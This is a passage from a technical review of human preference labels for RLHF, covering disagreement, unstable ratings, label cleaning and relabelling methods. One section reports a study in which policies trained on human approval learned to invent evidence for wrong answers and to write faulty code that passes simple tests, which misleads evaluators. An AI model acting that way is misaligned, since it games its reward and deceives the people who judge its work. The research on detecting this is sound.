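In these simulations, a model could still fall short of the annotators' agreement if it lacked information they used. The same may be true of the research reports, because a rubric can omit something the experts noticed. The 65.68% may therefore reflect the method as much as the labels.

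Agreement among experts doesn't show how accurate they are. Accuracy usually can't be observed, which is the starting point of *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021).

Even an imperfect predictor can be useful in training. Lv and colleagues trained a research system with different rubrics as the reward and tested it on a benchmark scored by model judges. The system scored 49.3 with rubrics from the trained rubric writer, 43.4 with rubrics from GPT-5 and 41.8 without this training.

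### Preferences that differ between people

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* asked people which answers they preferred, without giving them a standard to apply. The project began with a survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers took 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice, and chose answers that expressed different values. For most prompts, the contrast was between traditional and secular values, or between security and self-expression. People could pick an answer from either end of the contrast, a balanced one, or an ordinary answer from a Llama model.

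In all five countries, people's average scores clustered around the balanced position, but many people leaned clearly towards each of the four combinations of values. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts. In English, almost all the answers fell on the secular and self-expressive side. The models' range covered only 41% of people's scores. Because the researchers chose answers to bring out differences in values, ordinary pairs of answers would probably divide people less.

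The similarity of the models' answers also limits what the judgments can show, because annotators can't express a preference for an answer they aren't offered. When the researchers sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average. When they instead asked the model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", this rose to 60%. They call the technique negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

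They also tested whether training could teach a model each set of values, using GPT-4o to pick the preferred answers. Fine-tuning on ordinary samples left win rates close to 50%, even when the answers came from 21 different models. Fine-tuning on the more varied answers from a single model raised win rates to about 70% to 90%. GPT-4o also judged the results in every condition, so its biases are unlikely to explain the difference. Collecting more labels on ordinary samples would have done little to close this gap.

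In the Community Alignment dataset, 3,603 annotators made 233,319 comparisons between varied answers. At least ten people labelled the same answers for each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can measure how opinions divide on those prompts.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found similar uniformity, though they did not study values. They asked 25 models to "Write a metaphor about time" and sampled 50 answers from each. Almost all the answers formed two groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". For another prompt, two models wrote exactly the same motto.

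They also collected 25 labels for each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended prompts. This many labels are needed to recognise a contested pair. If opinion is evenly split, three annotators will still all agree a quarter of the time, but at least 20 out of 25 will agree only 0.4% of the time. On many of the 500 pairs, the labels were widely spread.

Reward models' and model judges' scores correlated less strongly with people's average ratings on contested pairs, and also on answers that people rated about equally. Jiang and colleagues suspect this is because the models learned mostly from pairs with a clear winner. But part of the drop is a statistical effect. If a judge's errors are as large as the real variation in quality, the correlation is 0.71. If the answers vary only half as much in quality, the same judge's correlation is 0.45, although it is no less accurate. The lower correlations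 still show where a reward model's scores are least reliable, but they don't necessarily show that it has a special weakness in handling disagreement.

Training a reward model on contested pairs as if they were settled does harm. If 60% of people prefer one answer, the matching score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and a reward model can learn this gap from the individual labels. If the developer instead makes the annotators agree, or records only the majority's choice, the pair looks unanimous and training keeps widening the gap. The labels no longer show what the other 40% preferred, so no later method can recover it. The reward model then also pushes the policy more strongly towards giving everyone the majority's answer.

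A larger reward model can handle some conflicts between preferences. Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, trained reward models on a mixture of five preference datasets for tasks such as summarising, answering questions and refusing harmful requests. The model with 1.4 billion parameters was less accurate on every dataset than one trained on that dataset alone. The model with 7 billion was more accurate than the specialised models on three of the five datasets. Increasing the size to 13 billion added little.

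These conflicts were mostly between datasets, though. A large model can learn one standard for summaries and another for chat because the prompt shows which applies. But when two people give opposite labels to the same answers about grief, nothing in the text shows whose preference the next user will share. A reward model of any size would need information about the user to match both preferences.

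Mixing the datasets also tended to make the reward models' probabilities less reliable, even where accuracy didn't fall. The researchers reduced this problem by adjusting each dataset's weight during training. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 2.8 to 1.4 percentage points, while accuracy stayed at about 72%. They then used each reward model to select answers for training a policy. GPT-4 preferred the policy from the better-calibrated model in 45% of comparisons and the other policy in 32%, with the rest tied. So a reward model's confidence can affect the policy even when its choices are equally accurate.

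### Preferences that change from one day to the next

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many labels don't record a preference at all. Their argument has five steps:

1. Preference training assumes that annotators have preferences about the answers, and that the labelling task captures those preferences.
2. Survey research since the 1960s has found that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form an opinion from whatever the question brings to mind. When researchers asked people the same political questions months apart, many gave almost unrelated answers.
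3. Annotation creates similar conditions when it asks about values or unfamiliar subjects and requires an answer.
4. The resulting errors can share a direction, in which case collecting more labels won't remove them.
5. Developers should therefore check whether labels are stable before they decide how to combine them.

For the third step, they use ratings from PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chatbots. They found 44 cases in which a person's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One annotator rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a friendly greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They judged that 25 of the 44 cases involved no real preference and that in another 14 the person seemed to have formed a view on the spot. For example, someone rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps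 because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

They also compared harm ratings for three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person rated two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and 0.

This shows that unstable ratings exist but not how common they are in preference data. The 44 cases were all inconsistent by definition, so the 25 without a real preference can't be used to estimate the share of such cases among all labels. Ratings can also change while the preference stays the same, as when a person scores two answers at 87 and 70 one day and 54 and 40 the next.

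The fourth step matters most for the ceiling but has the weakest support. The main evidence is the link between consistency and stricter harm ratings, but the way the researchers measured consistency may have produced this link. The ceiling would be lower if annotators shared a reaction to irrelevant wording, but not if their inconsistency were random.

One of several objections the researchers answer is that existing methods already handle unstable choices, since someone who picks A 75% of the time has a weak preference that a reward model can learn. They accept this for views that people form on the spot, but reply that these methods can't distinguish a weak preference from a reaction to wording or from no preference at all. The reply is convincing about wording but less convincing about having no preference, because random choices lead a reward model to give both answers the same score,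 which is correct.

The researchers also dispute the claim that inconsistent annotators simply aren't paying attention, since inconsistencies also occur among people who pass attention checks and vary with the content and wording of the prompt. They say repeating questions need not cost too much, because a small sample is enough. They note that safety training, personalisation and evaluation still rely on human feedback, though some people expect it to matter less as models train on tasks with checkable answers. They concede that nobody knows how much unstable labels affect trained models.

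*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested this more directly, asking people to choose between answers rather than rate them. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| Original choice | Preferred the same answer again | Share |
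|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

These figures are rough because they come from only ten people. Even if all 75 choices were independent, the true overall rate could plausibly be from about 57% to 79%, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. The remaining 32% are not necessarily reversals, because people could change their answer to "about the same".

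If we ignore ties, a repeat rate of 68% is consistent with people picking their usual favourite 80% of the time. A model that learned those favourites could predict about 80% of their choices. If the variation is random, asking the same person several times would also help to identify their favourite.

The result also affects how to interpret disagreement between people. If everyone picks the same favourite 80% of the time, two people will agree on 68% of pairs, and one person judging the pairs twice will be consistent on 68% too. Disagreement is evidence of a real difference in taste only if people agree with themselves more often than with each other. The study of research reports found 71.4% agreement between experts but had no repeated judgments, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement came from differences between experts and how much from each expert's own inconsistency. The flat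 results on subjective tests in *WorldPM* are ambiguous in the same way.

### Errors that annotators miss

A person can clearly and consistently prefer correct answers and still be unable to recognise them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training on human approval makes this problem worse. They used policies with 7 billion parameters, which are small and dated by current standards.

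In one task, the policy answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right, with the story in front of them. In the other task, the policy wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to test it. The researchers relied on readers with no time limit to determine the right answers about the stories, and on much more thorough tests to determine whether the programs were correct. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments.

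After reinforcement learning, people approved more of the policy's work, but that work was rarely more correct than before. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Task and source of the reward | Outputs people approved | Wrong outputs people accepted | Mistaken judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained for the task | +6.0 | +24.1 | +15.6 |
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 | +23.5 | +7.4 |
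| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | +18.3 | +14.4 |

The policies had learned to invent supporting evidence for wrong answers and to write faulty programs that passed simple tests. On questions about the stories, people accepted 65% to 70% of the trained policies' wrong answers in the comparison. At those rates, a majority vote would usually accept even more of them.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) casts doubt on whether ordinary training would have this effect. It found that the original study's code cut the stories off after a few hundred words. In about 86% to 88% of cases, the policy did not have enough of the story to work out the answer. The reward model received none of the story. Neither model could learn to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so training could reward only persuasive argument.

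When they repeated the experiment with the general reward model, a newer language model, step-by-step reasoning and the full stories, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the new model but cut the stories short again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain on the other two tasks, and they consider the underlying risk plausible. The original experiment is therefore still good evidence that people can miss errors in persuasive answers, but weak evidence that standard training makes those errors much harder to spot.

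The repeated experiment also supports giving judges the information they need to find errors they would otherwise miss. For human annotators, this could mean access to sources, more time, or a model that points out claims to check. Lv and colleagues used human reviewers and a language model to remove reports with obvious factual errors or disorganised citations before the experts compared the rest. They did not report how many errors this screening caught or whether it improved the experts' choices.

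In *RubricBench*, people were far less accurate with model-written criteria than with expert ones. Model judges are also poor substitutes for people on questions of taste. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a model judge with access to users' personal information predicted 59.6% of their strong preferences, while a reward model trained on other participants' choices predicted 72.8%. The judge also picked the personalised answer much more often than users did. Developers would do better to use models to check facts, such as a drug dose, than to decide matters of taste, such as which tone a user prefers.

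Getting annotators to agree can improve the labels when some of them have missed an error. Suppose two of three annotators choose the long paracetamol answer because they don't know the safe limit. A vote produces the wrong label, but if the third annotator shows the others a dose table, all three can agree on the right one. When annotators disagree over religious and secular answers about grief, no such evidence could show that one group is mistaken, and persuading its members to change their labels would only hide what they want.

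Some pairs involve both problems, such as two answers about grief that differ in tone and in what they claim about a sleeping pill. Annotators can settle the medical claim together and then each record their own preference about the tone. If a developer has to choose a single answer, Xu and colleagues suggest doing as courts do, issuing one ruling but recording the dissenting opinions.

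## Correcting labels already collected

Developers have tens of millions of labelled preference pairs, and many of the labels are wrong. Correcting an old label can cost less than collecting a new pair, because the prompt and both answers already exist. But the person or model that corrects a label may share the bias that made it wrong.

Suppose an annotator chose the long paracetamol answer with the dangerous daily limit. The developer has five options:

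- Re-annotation: a person or model judge compares the same two answers again and gives a new label, which may confirm or reverse the old one.
- Filtering: the developer removes the pair.
- Flipping: the developer reverses the label without a fresh comparison, because of a warning sign such as a reward model scoring the rejected answer higher.
- Down-weighting: the developer keeps the label but gives it less influence on training.
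- Fresh collection: the developer pays for labels on new answers from the current policy instead.

Filtering, flipping and down-weighting all depend on a way to find bad labels. How accurate it is explains much of why published results differ.

### Choosing what to relabel

For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, researchers at Skywork AI gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. Language models had written at least part of the text in over 99% of the pairs. The work had two stages, and people took part only in the first, which covered fewer than a million pairs in eight rounds.

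Before anyone judged a pair, language models described it. They recorded the type of task, whether the question had an objective answer, how controversial it was and which qualities the user probably wanted. They also wrote a guideline for judging that particular pair, which is in effect a rubric for one comparison. Annotators corrected these descriptions for the pairs they checked. Each round then had four steps:

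1. Train a reward model on labels from model judges, and test it on the pairs that people have checked.
2. Search the unchecked pairs for ones similar to those human-checked pairs, taking more where the reward model did badly.
3. Have several language models label the pairs found, with up to eight similar human-checked pairs as examples. Each model votes more than once, and the researchers combine the votes.
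4. Add newly human-checked pairs to the test set.

In the second step, the number of similar pairs to fetch, k, depends on p, the probability that the reward model gives to the human label:

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5

k = 8(1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5

If the reward model gives the correct answer a 73% chance of winning, the search fetches 3 similar pairs, because 8 × 0.27 is 2.16, which rounds up to 3. If the model picks the wrong answer, the search fetches 8. It fetches one pair even when the model is correct with 95% confidence. The rule therefore concentrates labelling where human judgements show the reward model is weak.

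The second stage covered the tens of millions of remaining pairs automatically, using two reward models. One was the best model from the first stage, and the other had trained only on human-checked labels. Model judges compared a pair's answers again, with human-checked examples as before, only if the best model disagreed with the original label. A pair stayed in the dataset if its original label agreed with the reward model trained on human-checked labels and with either the best model or the judges. About 5 million pairs passed without needing a description or a new label.

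### More data helped only after correction

The researchers tested whether this work helped on an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs produced a reward model no better than the seed model they started from, while adding curated pairs kept improving the reward model. They also trained a reward model on nearly all the popular public preference datasets combined. It averaged 68.9 on seven benchmarks, slightly below the 69.4 of the model trained on the best single dataset.

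The next table gives reward model scores during the first stage. The filtered versions contain only pairs that passed the checks. The last column is for a version that also includes pairs that failed, with their labels flipped.

| Round | No curation | Filtered by models alone | Filtered with human guidance | Human guidance plus flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70.0 | 71.0 | 71.0 | 73.0 |
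| 1 | 70.5 | 71.5 | 74.0 | 77.0 |
| 4 | 71.0 | 72.2 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| 5 | 72.5 | 73.4 | 76.8 | 82.0 |
| 8 | 72.2 | 74.2 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Human-guided filtering led model-only filtering by 2.5 points after one round and 4.8 after eight. The widening gap suggests that human guidance makes performance improve faster as data is added, a rare finding in research on annotation. It isn't proof, because each round added different kinds of pairs as well as more of them. The model-only version also reused reward models from each round, which may have given it some indirect human help. If so, the true gap is larger.

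The process may also have removed a bias towards attractive style that annotators and models shared. On the hard section of the RM-Bench benchmark, where the worse answer has the more attractive style, the final 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 86.5, compared with 49.3 for the team's earlier model of the same size. Removing such a systematic error could raise the limit on how much preference data can improve a model.

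The final model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. The researchers then added pairs with flipped labels from the 14 million pairs they had discarded, and the average rose to 88.6. They did not check the flipped labels thoroughly and warn that some may be wrong or reflect unusual tastes.

### What people contributed

Guidelines seemed to make human labels slightly more useful in the comparison described earlier. A third version of that comparison, in which annotators also had tools, gained far more:

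| What annotators had | Reward model score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Seed model, no new labels | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also the description and guideline | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Also search engines and language models | 74.2 | +3.2 |

The same annotators labelled a different set of pairs under each condition. Before the comparison, reward models trained on the three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain could therefore be chance, and the 0.7-point gain from adding the guideline is only slightly larger than the earlier differences. The gain from tools is much too large for those differences to explain. The comparison covers only one round, so it doesn't show whether the advantage would grow.

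Annotators produced the labels in the last row with help from software. They had to check facts with a search engine, and they had a language model run code. For many questions with objective answers, a language model had marked each answer as correct or incorrect before the annotator saw it. Annotators made the final decision and could not leave it entirely to a model. The result therefore supports giving people tools, and is weaker evidence about people working alone.

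In a related test, filtering by models alone improved the seed model by only 0.1 points, while human curation improved it by 2.3. Model labelling scored 0.9 points higher when the models' instructions included similar human-checked examples.

To see how well each method reproduces careful labels, the researchers labelled the human-checked pairs again. These are the shares that matched the original labels:

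| Who labelled the pairs | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without models | 81% | 76% |
| Models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-checked examples | 93% | 84% |

The combination seems to beat people working alone, but the test is biased towards it. The original annotators had used language models, so their labels probably contain some of the models' judgments. The examples also came from the same human-checked collection, so the models may have learned that collection's conventions as well as the right answers. The 93% figure measures agreement with one team's standard, and accuracy could be lower.

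Fewer than 20 human annotators together produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. Each label cost between $0.10 and $0.70. The models classified about three quarters of the pairs as having an objective answer, so the results mostly concern questions that can be settled by looking something up. Annotators also skipped pairs they could not decide, and the researchers acknowledge that following a set guideline may leave out minority preferences.

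### Effects on the policy

Most of these scores come from reward model benchmarks, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* shows that a single benchmark can be misleading. Among 31 open reward models, an increase from about 80 to over 90 on the first RewardBench did not reliably come with higher scores on seven newer tests. The paper's appendix also uses several reward models to train policies. The policy scores below are averages over four benchmarks of open-ended answers.

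| Reward model used for training | Its own average score | Llama 3.1 8B policy | Qwen2.5 7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, imitation of good answers only | | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Earlier model, 8 billion parameters | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Earlier model, 27 billion | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| New model, 4 billion | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| New model, 8 billion | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

Better reward models produced better policies here, but the policies improved less than the reward models did. The best new reward model scored 14.6 points higher than the earlier 27-billion-parameter one, and the policies trained with it scored 6.5 and 3.3 points higher. In a separate check on a private test set, the best new model agreed with people 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o.

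The reward models compared here differ in how much data they used as well as in how people and models labelled it, so the comparisons show that the process works as a whole. Nobody trained policies on the three sets of human labels, so it is unknown whether the 3.2-point gain from tools would lead to a better policy.

### Finding bad labels without people

Reward models can find many labelling mistakes without new human labels. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, trained ten reward models on Anthropic's data, each with the pairs in a different order. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's and averaged the result across the models, calling this preference strength. It was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, even though the models had trained on those labels.

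They checked the measure on held-out pairs by having GPT-4 label them again. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the pairs with the greatest preference strength, 54.4% of those near zero and 16.4% of those with the lowest. They then trained a new reward model on each tenth of the training data:

- Training on the lowest 20% gave accuracy below chance. After the researchers flipped these labels, the pairs were about as useful as ordinary ones.
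- Training on the next 20% gave accuracy close to chance.
- The remaining pairs helped, though the reward model overfitted on the top 10%.

Flipping every doubtful label would therefore be a mistake, since near-ties have little to correct. Wang's team instead turned preference strength into a probability. If the average gap is −2, the new label gives the originally chosen answer a 12% chance of being better. In 100 comparisons on harmful prompts, a policy trained with the resulting reward model won 69 and lost 7 against an ordinary one. On helpfulness, it won 24, lost 16 and tied 60.

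Testing only on the original labels can also make cleaning look less effective than it is, because it may favour a model that has learned the labels' mistakes. The ordinary reward model reached a higher peak accuracy than the corrected models on the original validation labels, but not on labels that GPT-4 had cleaned.

Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, examined why labels in the same dataset are unreliable, using eight public reward models that had done well on RewardBench. All eight disagreed with 7% of the human labels, and five to seven of them disagreed with another 19%. In one pair, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the annotator preferred a response that suggested asking the dog over one that recommended a dog bed and toys.

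Three people then reviewed 40 pairs from each level of agreement. Unlike the original annotators, they could say that both answers were good or both were bad. Plain mistakes made up 64% of the problems in pairs where all eight reward models had disagreed with the label. When the reviewers disagreed with one another, it was usually because of taste, different criteria, or different views of how bad a fault was. When both answers were bad, most gave harmful advice or were wrong or irrelevant.

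The researchers' source-aware cleaning flips labels that all eight models reject, since most of these labels are mistakes. In the harmlessness data, it removes pairs where only one to three models agree with the label, because both answers are often bad. It keeps everything else, including disputed helpfulness pairs that may reflect real differences in taste.

With GPT-4o as the judge, a policy trained on the cleaned data won or tied 77 of 100 comparisons with one trained on the original data. Counting ties makes this result look stronger than it is, because two identical policies that tied 40% of the time would each score 70%. The researchers also report that accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 72% to 83%, but they tested each model on its own version of the data. The cleaned test set had fewer wrong or disputed labels, so accuracy would have risen somewhat even if the model had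 learned nothing new.

### Whether to remove a label or flip it

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) introduced a benchmark, PrefCleanBench, and used it to compare 13 cleaning methods on four preference datasets. Yeh and Li trained a Llama 3 policy with DPO on each cleaned dataset and scored its answers with a reward model not used in the cleaning. The table shows average rewards for some of the methods. Higher is better, but rewards can't be compared across columns.

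| Cleaning method | Anthropic | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o rejects the label: remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o rejects the label: flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Most of six reward models reject it: remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Most of six reject it: flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| All six reject it: remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
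| All six reject it: flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |

Removing pairs that most of the six models rejected gave the highest reward on every dataset. Across the five warning signs that the researchers tested with both removal and flipping, removal did better in 16 of 20 comparisons. Many of the rejected HelpSteer2 pairs they read had unusable prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any information about them, and flipping the label can't fix a bad prompt.

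The two projects identified bad labels with very different accuracy, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the large gain from flipped labels in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. When the Skywork researchers used two older reward models to choose which labels to flip, people agreed with only about 60% of the flips. When they used their own two reward models, people agreed with 92%. By the (2q − 1)² rule used earlier, a flipped label that is right 60% of the time is worth 0.04 of a perfect one, while one that is right 92% of the time is worth 0.71. Removing the pair instead of flipping its label therefore loses almost nothing at 60% accuracy but a lot at 92%.

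The round-by-round scores support this. Flipping labels with human guidance added 4 points by the eighth round, while flipping them with models alone lowered the score in seven of the nine measurements. On Anthropic's data in PrefCleanBench, flipping also worked better than removal when all six reward models disagreed with the label, which fits the earlier finding that most such labels are plain mistakes.

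Some of the PrefCleanBench results are hard to explain. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs that most of the six models reject raised the reward by a third, but removing only the subset that all six reject cut it by almost half. Results may vary a lot from one training run to the next. The scoring model, like the six that did the cleaning, performs strongly on RewardBench, and it may favour the same kinds of responses.

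Yeh and Li suggest that voting works better than a single judge because it removes more pairs in which both answers are equally harmful. The advantage more likely comes from better decisions on pairs that do have a better answer. If the judges were simply guessing on equally harmful pairs, voting would remove fewer of them. A single judge would reject half of the labels, while at least four of six judges would reject the same label only 34% of the time.

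Cleaning also helped most where the labels were likely to be poor. The researchers repeated the majority-vote removal with four other base models. Across all five models, including the original Llama 3, removal raised the average reward in all ten tests on Anthropic's data and PKU-SafeRLHF, but in only five of ten on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. NVIDIA's annotators had already resolved many unclear cases for HelpSteer2, so there may have been less to gain from cleaning it.

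### Treating each label as possibly wrong

*RE-PO* estimates the probability that each label is correct and updates that estimate while the policy trains. RGPO, the method for weighting annotators described earlier, compares several people's labels on the same pair, but RE-PO needs only one label per pair because it compares that label with the policy's own prediction.

If p is the probability that the policy's implied preferences give to the label, and η is the annotator's estimated reliability, the probability that the label is right is

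w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

For an annotator who is right 90% of the time, w is also 0.9 when the policy gives the label a 50% chance of being correct (p = 0.5). If the policy gives it a 10% chance, w falls to 0.5 and the label has no effect. At 2%, w is 0.16, so training mostly pushes the policy towards the other answer. The annotator's reliability is then updated to the average w over all their labels, and the two calculations repeat throughout training.

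With DPO, this raised a Mistral policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 28.5% to 35.5%, and a Llama 3 policy's from 40.8% to 44.1%. On MultiPref, the gains were 3.0 and 4.4 points. A much simpler technique, which treats every label as slightly uncertain, did better in a few cases.

The 7-point gain probably overstates the benefit. It came from a run that started with an assumed reliability of 0.9. With starting values of 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99, the Mistral policy scored between 30.9% and 31.4%, a gain of about 2.5 to 3 points. A developer who can't try several settings should expect a gain closer to this smaller one.

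The method can recover annotators' true reliability if the policy's predictions already match the true preferences. In a test with artificial noise, its estimates followed the real values closely. But if the policy favours longer responses as the annotators do, it will give high confidence to labels that favour length. The researchers acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could cause the method to treat the wrong labels as reliable.

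*Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach, collaborative reward modelling, in which two reward models choose training data for each other. Each model picks the pairs in a batch whose labels best agree with its own scores, and the other model trains on them. Training starts with easier pairs. The developer has to estimate the share of bad labels in advance, because the estimate determines how many pairs each model passes on.

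With no added noise, this method raised average accuracy from 72.4% to 76.9%. With 40% of labels flipped at random, accuracy rose from 63.4% to 68.2%. The policies' win rate against reference answers on helpfulness also rose, from 32% to 44%. A reward model that filtered its own training data did worse than one with a partner, presumably because it reinforced its own mistakes. However, two models trained on the same data can still share a bias, and tests with randomly flipped labels can't detect it.

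### When people should do the relabelling

On price alone, models should do almost all of the relabelling. In an example budget, the Skywork researchers assume that a human label costs $0.50 and a label from a model judge guided by human examples costs $0.05. Even an unguided judge would be better value than a person at that $0.05 price. Under the (2q − 1)² rule, its 75% agreement on objective questions makes each label worth 0.25 of a perfect one, while a label from an unaided person, at 81%, is worth 0.38. Ten judge labels, for the price of one human label, would then be worth 2.5 perfect ones. On subjective questions, ten judge labels would be worth 0.68 and one human label 0.27.

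This holds only if the judges' errors are random, and the poor results from model-only filtering suggest that they aren't. Reward models that score long answers too highly will reject a label that correctly ranks the short paracetamol answer first. Filtering then deletes the label that could have trained the next reward model to take the dose into account. Human labels are worth paying for when they contain information that the models lack, and a fairly small number can then guide a much larger number of model labels.

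How well models can relabel data also depends on the type of question. The Skywork researchers found models with tools more reliable than ordinary annotators on mathematics and code. When they combined their model judges into a panel, it scored higher than their best reward model on a test of correctness (89.6 against 87.2) but lower on a test of human preferences (75.7 against 79.8). Much stronger judges have appeared since, which has probably further weakened the case for having people relabel checkable answers, but on matters of taste a model's answer is only a prediction of what people would choose.

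Yeh and colleagues suggest using reward models to choose which pairs people should review. Annotators would recheck labels that conflict with every model's ranking, and developers would assign extra annotators to pairs that the models rank differently. In Anthropic's data, the first group is only 7% of the labels, and many of those are simple mistakes. The second group is much larger and includes real differences in taste, so extra labels there may measure disagreement more than correct it. Under this plan, nobody would recheck a wrong label that matches every model's ranking. Checking a small random sample would help to catch those errors.

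### Why repeated passes yield less

The first pass over a dataset has the most errors to find. Suppose 25% of labels are wrong, and each check reverses 80% of the wrong labels but also 5% of the right ones. If the checks make independent mistakes, the results are:

| Pass | Wrong labels before | Share of reversals that are justified | Wrong labels after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 84% | 8.8% |
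| 2 | 8.8% | 61% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 52% | 5.9% |

By the third pass, almost half the reversals make a correct label wrong, and the error rate can't fall below 5.9% however often the developer repeats the check. If the same judge gives the same verdicts each time, even the second pass changes nothing. To reduce errors further, the developer needs a more accurate check, such as a reviewer with a dose table.

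Each Skywork round added new pairs instead of rechecking old ones, so the rounds don't test this directly. Their gains shrank, though unevenly. With flipped labels included, the score rose by 4.0 points in the first round and by 1.0 in the last three rounds combined. Without flipped labels, the last round alone added 1.8 points. The largest improvement came later, when the automatic second stage applied what was learned in the first to millions more pairs. About 290,000 curated pairs were enough to beat the best earlier open model, and the researchers suggest stopping once another million pairs adds less than about 0.3 points.

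Filtering out more pairs can also lower the reward. When Yeh and Li removed the UltraFeedback pairs with the smallest reward gaps, the average reward fell from 4.11 with the untouched data to 3.99 with 10% removed and 3.73 with 40% removed. Relabelling, even if done perfectly, doesn't change the answers themselves. If both answers in a pair are bad, or the policy no longer writes anything like them, it can learn little from a corrected label.

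## New labels on the current model's answers

Collecting new data usually costs more per pair than relabelling, but it covers kinds of answers that did not exist when the developer built the original dataset.

### How a dataset goes stale

Suppose a policy's answers about combining paracetamol and ibuprofen are initially 40 to 120 words long, and the shorter ones often leave out the daily limits. When two answers differ by 40 words, annotators choose the longer one 73% of the time, so the reward model learns to add about 1 point for 40 extra words. After training against this reward model, the policy writes about 280 words.

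In a second round, annotators compare answers of 260 and 300 words from the new policy. Both give the right limits and the extra words are padding, so annotators choose the longer answer only 45% of the time. The old reward model predicts that they will choose it 73% of the time. The first dataset's labels are correct, but it has no answers longer than 120 words, so relabelling it can't fix the reward model's error.

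The new pairs are also harder to judge. The gap in quality has shrunk from 1 point to 0.2, so annotators now pick the better answer 55% of the time instead of 73%. By the (2q − 1)² rule used earlier, the developer needs about 21 times as many labels to be equally sure which answer is better.

At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) saw accuracy fall in this way when they tested one reward model on three kinds of answer in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The reward model predicted annotators' choices 74% of the time for answers from the initial model, 70% for answers picked by best-of-N, and 67% for answers from policies trained by reinforcement learning. It had trained on all three kinds, so outdated training data alone can't explain the fall. Better answers are probably harder to tell apart, but the reward model had also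 seen fewer answers from the reinforcement learning policies than of the other two kinds.

### One round, step by step

A round of fresh collection has five steps:

1. Sample: the current policy writes at least two answers to each prompt. The developer may add answers from other recent versions for variety.
2. Label: annotators compare the answers using the current rubric, and several people judge some of the pairs.
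3. Retrain: the developer trains a new reward model on the old and new labels.
4. Optimise: the developer trains the policy against the new reward model.
5. Revise: a reviewer reads the pairs on which annotators split, and adds a rule if the cause was a gap in the rubric and not a difference in taste.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested several versions of the third and fourth steps over four rounds, using a policy of 410 million parameters. In each round, a larger reward model labelled answers to 1,000 prompts. Training the new reward model on the labels from every round worked much better than using only the latest labels or a fixed-size sample from all rounds. Restarting the policy from the original model each round was reliable. Policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover if they had over-optimised in that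 round.

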